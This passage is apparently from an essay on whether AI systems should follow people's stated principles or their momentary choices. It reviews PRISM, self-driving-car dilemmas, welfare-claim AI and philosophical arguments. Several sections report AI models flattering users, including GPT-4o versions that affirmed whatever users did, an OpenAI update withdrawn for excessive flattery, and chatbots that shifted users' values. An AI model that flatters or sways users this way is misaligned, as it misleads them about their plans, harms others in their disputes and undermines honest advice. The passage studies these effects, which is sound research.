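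That link is small. If one person's priority for a quality is one standard deviation higher than another's, a one-standard-deviation improvement in that quality raises the first person's rating by about 0.9 points more than the second's. The gap between the best and worst rating in a typical conversation was 52 points. Still, the link means part of the apparent conflict between what people say and what they choose came from measuring the wrong thing.

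Another part came from gaps in the survey. It didn't ask about length, which had a stronger association with ratings than any other feature of the text, at 5.6 points for each standard deviation. People who say they want facts but rate longer replies higher aren't necessarily contradicting themselves, because longer replies also struck people as more factual. When people did mention length, their ratings were consistent with their comments. Those who had asked for shorter replies in feedback on earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. The researchers had told the models to keep replies to about 50 words, so people may value extra length less in today's much longer answers.

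People also can't reward a quality they can't detect. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 replies that made factual claims. Nine of those replies contained at least one error, and in two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. Truthfulness was the most common request in the general statements, but someone who doesn't know that a book title is invented has no reason to mark the reply down.

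Flattery is a harder case because users can often see it. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 participants two years after the original study to talk to four models and rate the conversations from 0 to 100. A language model then scored the chatbots' replies from 1 to 10 on traits such as sycophancy and specificity. With length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher, and each extra point of specificity with one 4.88 points higher.

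By these figures, the café owner might not choose the flattering reply. Suppose the candid reply, which criticizes her rent estimate in detail, is 2 points more specific and 4 points less sycophantic. It gains 9.8 points for specificity and loses 9 for being less sycophantic, so it scores slightly higher overall. But the figures are correlations, and because they pool everyone's ratings, they don't show whether the people who had asked for candour also rewarded flattery.

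The follow-up also suggests that experience using AI does little to change people's general principles. The share of these participants who used AI every day rose from 5% in 2023 to 32% in 2025. When Kirk and colleagues showed them the statements they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. It's easy to agree with your own words, and some people might have written something different from scratch. About 47% edited their statements when given the chance, but the edits were small on average.

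PRISM also does not isolate the effect of generality, because the general questions always came first and were about AI language models as a group, while the ratings were of replies from particular models. But unlike the comparison between HelpSteer2 and PRISM, it holds the person and the date constant, and it gives little sign that people apply different values to single replies. Most of the mismatch has more ordinary explanations, such as topics that never raised the issue and errors that users missed.

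### A similar result about language models

*Are We Aligned?* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed, 2025) tested eight language models. Fairness ranked first among values in the abstract, and the models put it in their top five in 99% of runs. They gave it less priority when they ranked requirements for software, such as a system that predicts credit card defaults. For three of the four systems, performance came first or second. Because the study tested language models, its results are not evidence of what people want.

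The paper takes its human figures from an earlier survey, *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022), whose participants never ranked the software requirements. The survey's representative sample of Americans did not put fairness in its top five. The result therefore gives no evidence on whether people change their priorities when they move from principles to cases.

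### Voting on statements and ranking replies

*Collective Constitutional AI* collected votes on statements, while OpenAI's 2025 exercise on its Model Spec collected rankings of replies. The voters saw statements such as "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible", without any example chatbot replies. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements because people in trial runs without example statements were often confused about what to propose.

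Neither group of participants had a say in how principles were turned into replies or rankings into general rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* also had no direct measure of whether the finished chatbot behaved as the public wanted. Bell and colleagues' method has a similar problem, so they call the constitutions it produces "candidates" and want the people affected to discuss and ratify them.

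A participant who votes only on principles can support both honesty and kindness without saying which should take priority when they conflict, as they do when the café owner's rent estimate is wrong. Ranking replies requires her to choose, but only for the prompts and replies that the organisers supply. If none of the four replies is dangerous, her ranking can't show how much she cares about avoiding danger.

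The Polis organisers' selection method may also have favoured vague statements. For each statement, they multiplied the estimated rates of agreement in the two opinion groups and kept those that scored at least about 0.723. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72 and just misses. A broad statement should pass more easily than a specific one, because each group can read it in its own way.

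People can agree on a general principle but mean different things by it. In nearly half of the PRISM statements, people asked for truthfulness, but Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that some meant claims with sources, some meant expert consensus, and others meant facts that are unpopular or politically incorrect. All of them could vote for "The AI should be truthful" and then disagree about a reply on vaccines. One PRISM user who asked about the safety of COVID vaccines dismissed the factually correct replies as propaganda.

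*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) defends written principles by arguing that the public can understand and debate them more easily than crowdworkers' choices. The flurk example supports this, since nobody could have guessed the annotator's reason from the choice alone. But people who see a principle without cases may not notice that they disagree about it, and then they can't debate the disagreement.

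When people can write in their own words, they often include exceptions to their principles. Some PRISM participants wanted an AI that avoids abusive language unless the user asks for it, or that never sounds human unless the user wants it to. Someone with the second preference may consistently follow it while choosing a formal reply in one conversation and a chatty one in the next, but a researcher who had recorded only "should not sound human" would count the chatty choice as a contradiction. In the Polis exercise, participants could only agree, disagree or pass when voting on a statement, so anyone who wanted to add an exception had to write a new statement and hope that others voted for it.

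OpenAI's participants ranked the replies to each prompt and then rated written criteria, which fall between general principles and judgments of single replies. A criterion like "points out errors in the user's figures" is more specific than "be honest" but more general than a verdict on one reply. Researchers can check whether a person's ratings of the criteria predict her ranking while the date, the prompt and her stake stay the same. However, people who have just ranked four replies may favour the criteria that justify their ranking. Asking half of them to rate the criteria first would show how much the order matters.

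## Rules for everyone and choices for oneself

A pollster could ask the café owner whether an assistant should tell a stranger that his rent estimate is too low, and then whether her own assistant should tell her the same about hers tonight. The first question gets her citizen's answer, which is what she wants as a rule for everyone, and the second gets her user's answer, which is what she wants when she uses the system herself. The questions are equally specific, and the date and the assistant can be the same in both, but her personal stake changes. The best-known evidence that such answers can differ comes from research on self-driving cars.

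### Cars that sacrifice their passengers

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of Americans about an unavoidable crash in which a self-driving car must either hit pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, and approval rose with the number of lives saved.

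The later surveys covered buying such cars and requiring them by law. In the table below, a self-sacrificing car kills its passenger when that saves more people, and a protective car never does. All answers are on scales that run to 100.

| Question | Participants | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Most moral way to program the car (0 = protect the passenger, 100 = minimize deaths) | 182 | Median 85 |
| Likelihood of buying a protective car | 259 | Median 50 |
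| Likelihood of buying a self-sacrificing car | 259 | Median 19 |
| Support for enforcing the sacrifice by law when it saves ten people | 376 | Mean between 33 and 46 (95% interval) |
| Likelihood of buying a car without such regulation | 393 | Median 59 |
| Likelihood of buying a car with such regulation | 393 | Median 21 |

The purchase questions in the second and third rows had people imagine a relative in the car with them, which may have made the self-sacrificing car especially unattractive. A fourth survey gives a cleaner comparison, because the same people judged the same car in the same crash and only the owner changed. Its 267 participants divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car, three times. The car that kills its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people to have, but only 33 as a car to buy. A car that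 swerves into one pedestrian to save ten scored well on all three counts, so participants still cared about the number of deaths when they thought about buying, but didn't want to be the one who died.

*The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, a commentary with the same title as the paper, objects that the scenarios gave participants only partial information and that the purchase questions don't fully capture willingness to buy. It proposes asking people how willing they would be to buy each car and to have others buy it, so that the questions match. That point is fair for the surveys that compared a moral rating with a purchase, but less so for the fourth, which already asked about other people's cars.

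The gap may also depend on how certain the passenger's death is. In four experiments reported in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) had people program their own cars to save either five pedestrians or the driver. Most chose the pedestrians, although the risk of injury affected their choices. People may accept a self-sacrificing rule for their own car more readily than the purchase questions suggest, at least when saving the pedestrians doesn't mean certain death for someone they love.

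### One goal, two answers

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which each person gains by not cooperating, but everyone is worse off if nobody cooperates. Suppose a city has a million residents, each of whom owns a self-driving car and also walks. Every year, ten cars at random end up in a crash that will kill either their one passenger or five pedestrians. The table shows one resident's yearly risk of dying in such a crash.

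| Her own car | If all other cars are self-sacrificing | If all other cars are protective |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sacrificing | 10 in a million | 60 in a million |
| Protective | 0 | 50 in a million |

A protective car lowers a woman's risk of dying by 10 in a million, whatever cars other people own. But if everyone buys a protective car, everyone's risk is 50 in a million, compared with 10 in a million if everyone buys a self-sacrificing one. If she cares only about her own survival, she should therefore buy a protective car and want everyone else to have a self-sacrificing one.

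Her two answers serve the same goal, and she can picture the crash in the same detail each time. In the weighted average used for the café owner, a change in what she has at stake alters how much she likes each option, while w, the weight she puts on purpose, can stay the same. Present bias isn't needed to explain the difference either, because both answers concern the same possible crash.

This explanation works less well for the law. If all the cars in a city would otherwise be protective, a law requiring self-sacrificing ones would cut a resident's risk from 50 in a million to 10, so even a selfish resident should vote for it. Yet average support for such laws was below the midpoint of the scale. Some participants may have distrusted the government with decisions about life and death. Others may have thought only about their risk as passengers, since the survey about regulated cars had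 them imagine riding in one, and forgotten their risk as pedestrians.

Bonnefon and colleagues also point out that the law could lead to more deaths if it put people off buying self-driving cars, which were expected to prevent up to 90% of accidents. Suppose these cars would save 90 lives a year in some city, and the self-sacrificing rule would save 4 more a year. If the law delayed the cars by one year, the rule would take more than 22 years to make up for the lives lost. Participants may not have reasoned this way, but someone who did could admire self-sacrificing cars and still oppose the law.

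### Passengers and pedestrians

If people answer according to their stake, they should be as self-protective when they imagine being pedestrians as when they imagine being passengers. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) reports seven studies that tested this. In the last one, 128 people in a Danish laboratory judged the same 28 dilemmas once each as an observer, a passenger and a pedestrian. Half had less than five seconds for each decision, and the others had up to a minute. The table shows how often they chose to kill the pedestrians.

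| Imagined role | With time to think | Under time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 43% | 32% |
| Observer | 50% | 39% |
| Passenger | 58% | 55% |

Taking the passenger's role and taking the pedestrian's role moved answers in opposite directions from the observer's, even though both are equally close to the crash and about to die in it. If closeness simply made people care less about a moral principle, both roles should have moved answers in the same direction. Construal level theory can explain this if self-protection counts as a low-level concern that matters more up close, but their different stakes in the outcome are enough to explain the result.

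Even when a question is about a rule for everyone, an observer's own stake can shape the answer. In the first six studies, which were online, observers answered much like passengers. In the first study, the car had to kill either one passenger or one pedestrian. The pedestrian died in 31% of observers' choices and 32% of passengers', compared with 23% of pedestrians'. Frank and colleagues suggest that people who often use cars think like passengers unless instructed otherwise, and 89% of the participants in that study had a driving licence.

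Taken together, however, the online studies showed clear differences between the roles only under time pressure. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) found stronger effects in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*. In four experiments, 1,390 people in Germany each took one role and had up to 15 seconds per decision. Passengers were always the least willing to sacrifice the passenger, and pedestrians the most willing. Even so, most people in the passenger's role would have sacrificed the passenger to save a group of pedestrians.

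Perhaps they only wanted to look unselfish. To check, Mayer and colleagues asked 1,380 people to imagine being a pedestrian whose death would save five passengers. Some said directly whether the car should kill the passengers instead. The rest answered in a way that hid their opinion. One group, for example, saw that statement next to another, "I was born in November or December", and said only whether both or neither were true, or exactly one. Let π be the share who want the car to save them, and p the share with birthdays in those two months, which is 0.158 in Germany. Then

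share answering "both or neither" = π × p + (1 − π) × (1 − p)

Researchers can't tell from the hidden answers what any individual thinks, but they can estimate the share of people who preferred not to die for the five passengers. If 57% answered "both or neither", that share would be about 40%. The estimate from the hidden answers was 40.1%, compared with 41.0% from the direct question. So about 60% preferred to die for the passengers, and they don't seem to have said so just to impress the researchers. They may still have been wrong about what they would want in a real crash.

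These majorities are compatible with people's reluctance to buy a self-sacrificing car. Mayer and colleagues asked how a car should act, which is a moral question even when participants are told "you are the passenger". Bonnefon and colleagues' purchase question asked what people would choose for themselves. Telling people to imagine a personal stake therefore moves their answers part of the way toward what they would say as users, but they are still judging as citizens how the car should act.

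### Claimants and everyone else

Some AI systems directly affect only some of the people who have opinions about them. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) studied such a case in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*. They asked people in the United States and Britain whether a public servant or an AI program should decide welfare applications. The AI was usually faster but wrongly rejected more applicants. It might, for example, decide a week sooner but make 5% more false rejections.

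People answered on a scale from 0, definitely a public servant, to 100, definitely the AI. In the American study, which had 987 participants, claimants were on average 5.9 points less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide. In the British study, with 1,462 participants, the gap was 5.7 points. These differences are small. When the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as a public servant, the British participants' answers had a standard deviation of 28.7 points, which would make the gap about 0.2 standard deviations (Cohen's d).

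A small gap can still matter when claimants are a minority. About 21% of the Americans who answered for themselves were claimants, so the group's average was about 1.2 points from the non-claimants' average and 4.7 points from the claimants'. A government that followed the group's average would mostly be following the views of people who had not applied for anything.

Half the participants had to answer from the other group's point of view. In the British study, they earned 3 pence for each answer within 5 points of that group's average. Dong and colleagues report how far off these answers were, and combining those errors with the gaps shows how far each group moved from its own opinion.

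| Average difference, in points | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants' own answers minus non-claimants' own answers | −5.9 | −5.7 |
| Change when non-claimants answered as claimants | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| Change when claimants answered as non-claimants | +1.1 | +4.8 |

In the United States, neither group's answers moved much toward the other's. In Britain, claimants moved most of the way to the non-claimants' answers, while non-claimants moved only about a quarter of the way to the claimants'. Non-claimants who had claimed other benefits, knew a claimant or expected to become one did not clearly move any closer than the rest.

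The instruction for non-claimants is a useful test of social distance because it replaced "someone else in your city is applying" with "you are applying". This hardly changed their answers. The difference between claimants' and non-claimants' answers was larger. But claimants have both a stake in the system and experience of applying, and they probably differ from other people in income and much else, so we can't tell from the studies which of these is responsible.

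In a third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, which is surprising because claimants are the ones waiting for the money. The evidence that claimants understand others better was also weaker in this study. They judged the importance of speed to non-claimants fairly well but misjudged the importance of accuracy by 8.0 percentage points, almost as much as non-claimants misjudged its importance to claimants (8.2).

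### How people rate flattery

The stakes are more personal in the café example because even useful criticism of a business plan can hurt. Several experiments have compared how people rate flattering and less flattering chatbots.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. One version treated whatever the user had done as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". Compared with users of the other version, its users rated its replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. They also trusted it more and were just as likely to describe it as objective.

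The flattery made them rate themselves about 1 point more in the right on 7-point scales, and about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. The same effects were larger in an experiment in which 804 people read a reply to someone else's conflict and imagined being that person. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published an expanded version of the study in *Science* that reports three experiments with 2,405 people. They also found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, so the flattering AI was close to what people already used.

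In these quarrels, as with self-driving cars, technology that favors its user can harm someone else. When the café owner's assistant praises a bad plan, the harm falls mostly on her. But when her brother's assistant assures him that he was right to shout at her, she may never get an apology. Each of them might enjoy an assistant that takes their side but want the other's to be more candid.

However, the second version of GPT-4o treated the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may have preferred flattery to condemnation without preferring it to honest, balanced advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one. In a study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make them blame the other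 person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two teams measured somewhat different things, but part of the effect on how people viewed their conflicts may have come from the harshness of the second version of GPT-4o.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one model. The objective version was told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, two others were told to flatter the user mildly or strongly, and the default version had no special instructions. In one study, 200 people discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the versions. In another, 198 people used one to get feedback on their emails. The researchers also tested each version on factual questions, with a simulated user who kept pushing for a wrong answer.

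| Version | Correct answers after pushback | Discussions that left the person less confident | Average gain in email score (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 13.9% | 0.34 |
| Default | 59.6% | 3.6% | 0.29 |
| Mildly flattering | 44.7% | 7.0% | 0.32 |
| Strongly flattering | 8.7% | 9.7% | 0.24 |

In the discussions, people rated the objective version lowest for respect and satisfaction. It averaged 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly flattering version. People also trusted the objective version less than the default one. The emails were about equally good whichever version people used.

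This doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. Nobody can check whether a four-day week "should become the standard", so participants had little chance to notice that the objective version was more reliable. Naveed and Fain also can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the chatbot expressed it. The difference matters for the café owner, who might welcome criticism of her rent estimate if it were tactful.

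More flattery than usual does not seem to win more approval. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in ratings between the default version and either flattering version. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants found a more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable than an ordinary one. The paper suggests that companies may already have adjusted their models to the amount of flattery users like.

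The effect is similarly modest in preference data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets of people's choices between replies. The chosen replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate, and choosing a reply that confirms a correct statement does not reward flattery.

### Approval in the moment and over time

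Small preferences can still have a large effect on a product if a developer trains on them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. Cheng and colleagues mention the public backlash against the update. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users in small trials had seemed to like the new model, and the company released it even though some expert testers felt it was slightly off.

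In this case, the replies won approval but the product drew complaints. We can't conclude that the same people changed their minds, because those who complained may not have been those who clicked the thumbs-up. The update also combined several changes, so the ratings may not have been the only cause. But the case shows that a developer who follows users' in-the-moment feedback can end up with a product that many users reject.

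Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Participants either talked about personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. Those with the flattering chatbot felt more understood by it, and this feeling grew over time. By the end, they were almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. Although they spent no less time with people, they were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), which a rating after one conversation could not have revealed.

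### Do the same people want candour?

In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, 500 people talked briefly with the flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, without labels, and 54.6% picked the flattering one to continue with. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, whereas those who picked the challenging one tended to say that it gave the most objective advice. But a separate group of 228 people answered the question about what they wanted from AI. To show that flattery wins over people who want candour in general, researchers have to ask the same people what they want from AI and which chatbot they would continue with.

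That group valued emotional support and reassurance more from people close to them than from AI (d = 0.77 and 0.64). They may still have wanted some from AI, just as someone can prefer to be comforted by her sister and also be glad of comfort from a chatbot.

Naveed and Fain likewise contrast their ratings with the PRISM participants' requests for truthfulness, but the ratings and requests came from different people. Even if the 49% who asked for truthfulness and the 54.6% who chose flattery came from the same population, only about 4% of people would have to be in both groups. Truthfulness also differs from candour, since an assistant can praise the café owner's idea without saying anything false and never mention the rent.

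The PRISM results on sycophancy also don't show whether the same people want candour as citizens and praise as users, because they pool everyone's ratings. The evidence for this conflict still comes mostly from comparing different groups, so it is unclear how common people like the café owner are.

### Values after a conversation

Using an AI system can also change the answer a researcher is trying to measure. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) showed this in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, an experiment with 200 Americans. Participants read about three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in a city where one's partner doesn't want to live. After each one, they wrote advice for the person who faced it and then completed a questionnaire about their own values.

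Only the second dilemma involved AI. Three quarters of the participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had instructed the models to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any values. The rest of the participants read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations instead.

The questionnaire grouped values into four kinds. Openness to change and self-enhancement, which includes achievement and power, are personal. Conservation, which includes security and tradition, and self-transcendence, which means concern for others, are social. With each kind measured relative to the person's average rating, the main score was

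personal focus = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

The numbers 4, 3, 5 and 5 are how many questions measured each kind. A positive score means someone puts personal values first. All groups began below zero, and the three that talked to a model moved above it after the conversations. Personal focus rose more in these three groups than in the group that only read, by 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini on a 6-point scale (d = 0.37 to 0.51).

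The rise came mainly from self-enhancement. Raw scores for self-transcendence, which includes caring about others, barely changed, but they looked lower relative to people's higher ratings of other values. After the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with AI, the groups no longer differed clearly. About a third of that convergence came from a gradual rise in the reading group, and the rest came from a fall in the other groups.

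Rahman and colleagues don't know what caused the shift. They suspect the models emphasize the individualistic values common in Western countries. But the people who talked to a model also spent about four minutes longer on the dilemma than those who read, and had to put their thoughts into words, so the extra reflection alone might have caused the shift. How much participants liked the model did not predict how far their values moved.

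The participants were always advising a stranger, so they had no stake in any of these dilemmas, yet their reported values still became more personal. So if someone gives a more self-interested answer after using an assistant than she gave a pollster, the conversation itself may be part of the reason, even if nothing she wants is at risk.

The questionnaire asked about people's values in life, not what they want from AI, so views on candour or safety might or might not shift in a similar way. Such a shift would matter most for researchers who use a chatbot to ask people about their values. If the chatbot talks with people first and records their values at the end, it may record a priority that would have faded by the next task.

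## Which answers should guide an AI system?

Many near and distant answers only seem to conflict. For example, people who want strict rules for a government AI and loose ones for a writing assistant are talking about different systems, so a developer can follow both answers. But a café owner might picture the same assistant each time, understand both replies, and still want candour as a rule and praise for her own plan tonight. More data about her preferences won't settle which answer the assistant should follow, so the developer needs a reason to give one more authority than the other.

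Developers can't stay neutral, because their training methods already favour the preferences people have at certain moments. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) summarizes earlier work by Carroll and colleagues on this point. Training a model to imitate people favours the preferences they had when they gave the demonstrations. Training on ratings favours what they think after an interaction, and the goals typical of recommendation systems favour whatever engages them at the time. A developer who trains on ratings therefore favours the café owner's view just after she reads a reply, even if nobody at the company discussed that choice.

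### Judging from afar

The argument for following distant answers goes like this:

1. When a choice is close, impulse and self-interest often lead people away from what they themselves think best.
2. Distance weakens impulse and self-interest but leaves people's sense of what is best intact.
3. An AI system should serve what people think best.
4. So when near and distant answers conflict, the system should follow the distant one.

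David Hume defended the first two premises in the eighteenth century. *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, a university study guide, quotes his remark that our passions "always plead in favour of whatever is near and contiguous", even when we are convinced that something more remote is better. But when Hume thought about what he would do in a year's time, he found that he always preferred the greater good. He used this to explain why people accept government. They know they will be tempted later, so they set up rules and officials to hold them to what they prefer from a distance. An assistant that is candid by default could hold the café owner to their distant preferences in the same way.

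Hume's argument doesn't depend on construal level theory, so the finding that distance makes people think only slightly more abstractly doesn't undermine it. He thought that near things influence us more because we imagine them more vividly, and present bias would support his conclusion just as well.

However, distance does not always remove impulse. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, whatever time of day the snack would arrive. Similarly, someone who has just read a news story about flattering chatbots may demand more candour from the assistants of 2036 than she would have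 the day before.

John Rawls proposed a more thorough way to remove self-interest. He asked what rules people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, talented or not. Rawls thought they would give priority to whoever ended up worst off. In the economist John Harsanyi's version, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes, people assume they have an equal chance of being anyone, and so give everyone's welfare equal weight.

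Suppose an assistant that takes its user's side in a quarrel leaves the user 3 points better off and the other person 5 points worse off. Someone with an even chance of being either of them would expect to lose a point, since 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 5 = −1. She would therefore choose an assistant that doesn't take sides.

Asking about a distant date is a poor substitute for the veil of ignorance, because a woman who answers a question about 2036 still knows that she runs a business and dislikes criticism. The veil also helps less with her business plan than with a quarrel, because the same person enjoys the praise tonight and pays the rent later. We could imagine that she doesn't know which of these moments she will live through, and add up the benefits across both. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that it's hard to say how much weight a person's past, present and future selves should get. This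 approach also ignores the practical unity that makes those selves one person.

Robin Hanson, the economist who writes the Overcoming Bias blog, is suspicious of distant ideals because he thinks our way of thinking about far-off things evolved largely to impress other people. Someone can sound brave by telling a pollster that machines should speak hard truths, without giving anything up. In *Near-Far Summary*, Hanson adds that because people are more idealistic about distant things, their ideals favour distant thinking over near thinking. So if the café owner says she would rather be held to her distant answer, that is weak support for it, because she is probably consulting the same ideals again. Turning a grand vision into a working system also requires adding a great deal of detail, and in the Overcoming Bias post on commitment, he fears that this detail would be too idealistic as well.

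Hanson's account of where ideals come from doesn't show that they are wrong. A person can want to look brave and also be right that she needs to hear about her rent. His point that people give up little by stating an ideal is more serious, but a developer can address it, for example by letting her lock her assistant into a candid setting for a month. If she accepts, she has committed to her ideal even though she may dislike the result.

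### Judging up close

Near answers have an advantage that has nothing to do with ideals:

1. People are the best judges of what they want when they know the details of a situation and bear the costs of their choice.
2. Someone using an assistant knows the details and bears the costs, while someone answering a general question usually does neither.
3. So when near and distant answers conflict, the system should follow the near one.

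Suppose the café owner already knows that her rent estimate is rough and has booked an accountant to check it on Monday. Tonight she wants to find out whether she still has the energy for the project. She would learn nothing new from criticism of the estimate, but some praise might help. Nobody who wrote a rule for all assistants years ago could have known about the accountant. Hume wrote that when we consider objects from a distance, all their "minute distinctions" vanish. He thought this improved our judgment, but here the right response depends on a detail as small as the accountant's appointment.

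The claim about consequences is weaker. Tonight, the café owner feels the discomfort of reading criticism, but she won't feel the consequences of missing it until she has signed the lease. If living with the consequences makes someone a good judge, the best judge is the café owner a year from now, when she is paying the rent. This argument therefore supports asking people afterwards at least as much as asking them in the moment.

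Near answers are also open to temptation, and flattery is worse than most temptations because it can be harder to recognize. Dieters know when they are eating cake, but in the experiments described earlier, people who used a flattering chatbot were just as likely to call it objective as people who used one that didn't flatter them. The café owner may therefore mistake praise for a real assessment.

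In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) would disregard a choice if the person misunderstood what she was choosing between. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. Stepping out doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car. By the same test, the café owner's choice of the praise should count for little if she thinks it means her plan has no serious flaws, and for much more if she knows the assistant is only cheering her on. A developer who records only which reply she picked can't tell these two cases apart.

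### When earlier and present wishes conflict

Medical ethics has a similar dispute over advance directives, documents in which people say what treatment they want if they later lose the ability to decide. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as remarkably happy. Dworkin supposed that years earlier, while still competent, she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. He argued that doctors should obey it. In his view, people care about how their lives go as a whole, not only how they feel from day to day, and only the earlier Margo could judge her life as a whole.

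The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed. She argued that the earlier Margo was guessing about a condition she had never experienced, and might not have foreseen how much she would enjoy her days. Many people also have no settled view of how their lives should go as a whole. Dresser thought doctors should protect the interests of the patient in front of them, who may no longer understand or care about the values in the document.

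Dworkin's reasoning favours the café owner's general request for candour, if that request expresses the kind of businesswoman she wants to be. Dresser's reasoning favours what she wants tonight, because she made the general request without knowing what tonight would be like.

But holding the café owner to her earlier request is harder to justify than holding Margo to hers. The café owner is competent tonight, so she can cancel her old instruction and understand what she is giving up. Dworkin's argument relied on Margo no longer being able to make such a decision. The café owner can also look back tomorrow and say which reply she is glad she got.

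An assistant could ask her whether she still wants problems pointed out. But if it asks only after finding a mistake in the plan, she will know there is one. It would have to ask before reading the plan, or ask every time.

### Adjusting principles and verdicts to each other

The café owner could revise both of her answers instead of choosing between them. Rawls called the end point of such revision reflective equilibrium. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, explains the method and recommends it to AI developers. People start from their "considered judgments", which they have reached calmly, knowing the relevant facts and without self-interest. They then look for principles that explain these judgments. When a principle and a judgment conflict, they revise whichever is less convincing.

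In one of Rawls's examples, the principle that it is just to do whatever the majority wants conflicts with the conviction that nobody may override a person's freedom of conscience, so Rawls gave up the principle. In 1979, Norman Daniels distinguished a wide version of this method, called reflective equilibrium, in which people also test principles and judgments against background theories, such as independently supported findings from psychology.

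The argument for using this method runs as follows:

1. People's general principles and their verdicts on cases can both be mistaken, so neither should always override the other.
2. Someone who has revised both until they fit together, and fit what she knows about the world, has better grounds for her views than someone who has not.
3. So an AI system should follow the views that survive this process.

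Suppose the café owner starts with the principle that assistants should tell people unwelcome truths. She then imagines a widow who asks whether her husband would have lived if she had called an ambulance sooner. A blunt "yes" seems cruel, because the widow can't do anything about it now. So the café owner narrows her principle: an assistant should volunteer an unwelcome truth if the person can still act on it. This covers her rent estimate, because she hasn't signed the lease. She then learns that people often mistake flattery for objectivity, so she trusts her own wish for praise less. She concludes that the assistant should tell her about the rent and be kind about it.

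This method tends to favor distant answers over near ones because it excludes judgments that people make in haste or out of self-interest. The café owner's choice that evening may well have been both hasty and self-interested, in which case it is excluded before any adjustment begins. Including it would bring in what she knew that evening, such as the appointment with the accountant, but also the temptation that the exclusion is meant to keep out.

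People might also end up with different views that are equally consistent. Suppose someone counts one point against her position for each exception in her rules, and c points for each original verdict she gives up. Candour seems wrong to her in three cases, and a single exception would cover all of them. Making the exception adds 1 point, and keeping the strict rule adds 3c. She will make the exception if c is more than 1/3 and keep the strict rule if c is less. Both positions are consistent, and consistency doesn't determine what c should be.

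Brophy reports the standard reply that people can compare such positions as scientists compare theories, by their scope, simplicity and fit with the evidence, but that won't settle a disagreement about how much simplicity should count. The disagreement may not matter for how an assistant speaks to each user, since the assistant can be blunt with one and gentle with another. But it does matter for rules that protect other people, such as a rule on whether the assistant should help a user deceive his business partner.

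The people who run the process can also lead participants to a conclusion. A group that first discusses five businesses ruined by flattery may reach a different conclusion from a group that first discusses five people who gave up good plans after harsh criticism. An AI system that guides the discussion may shift people's values without anyone intending it, as chatbots seemed to do in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues. If groups with different cases and different guides reached the same conclusion, that would be much better evidence that the conclusion was their own.

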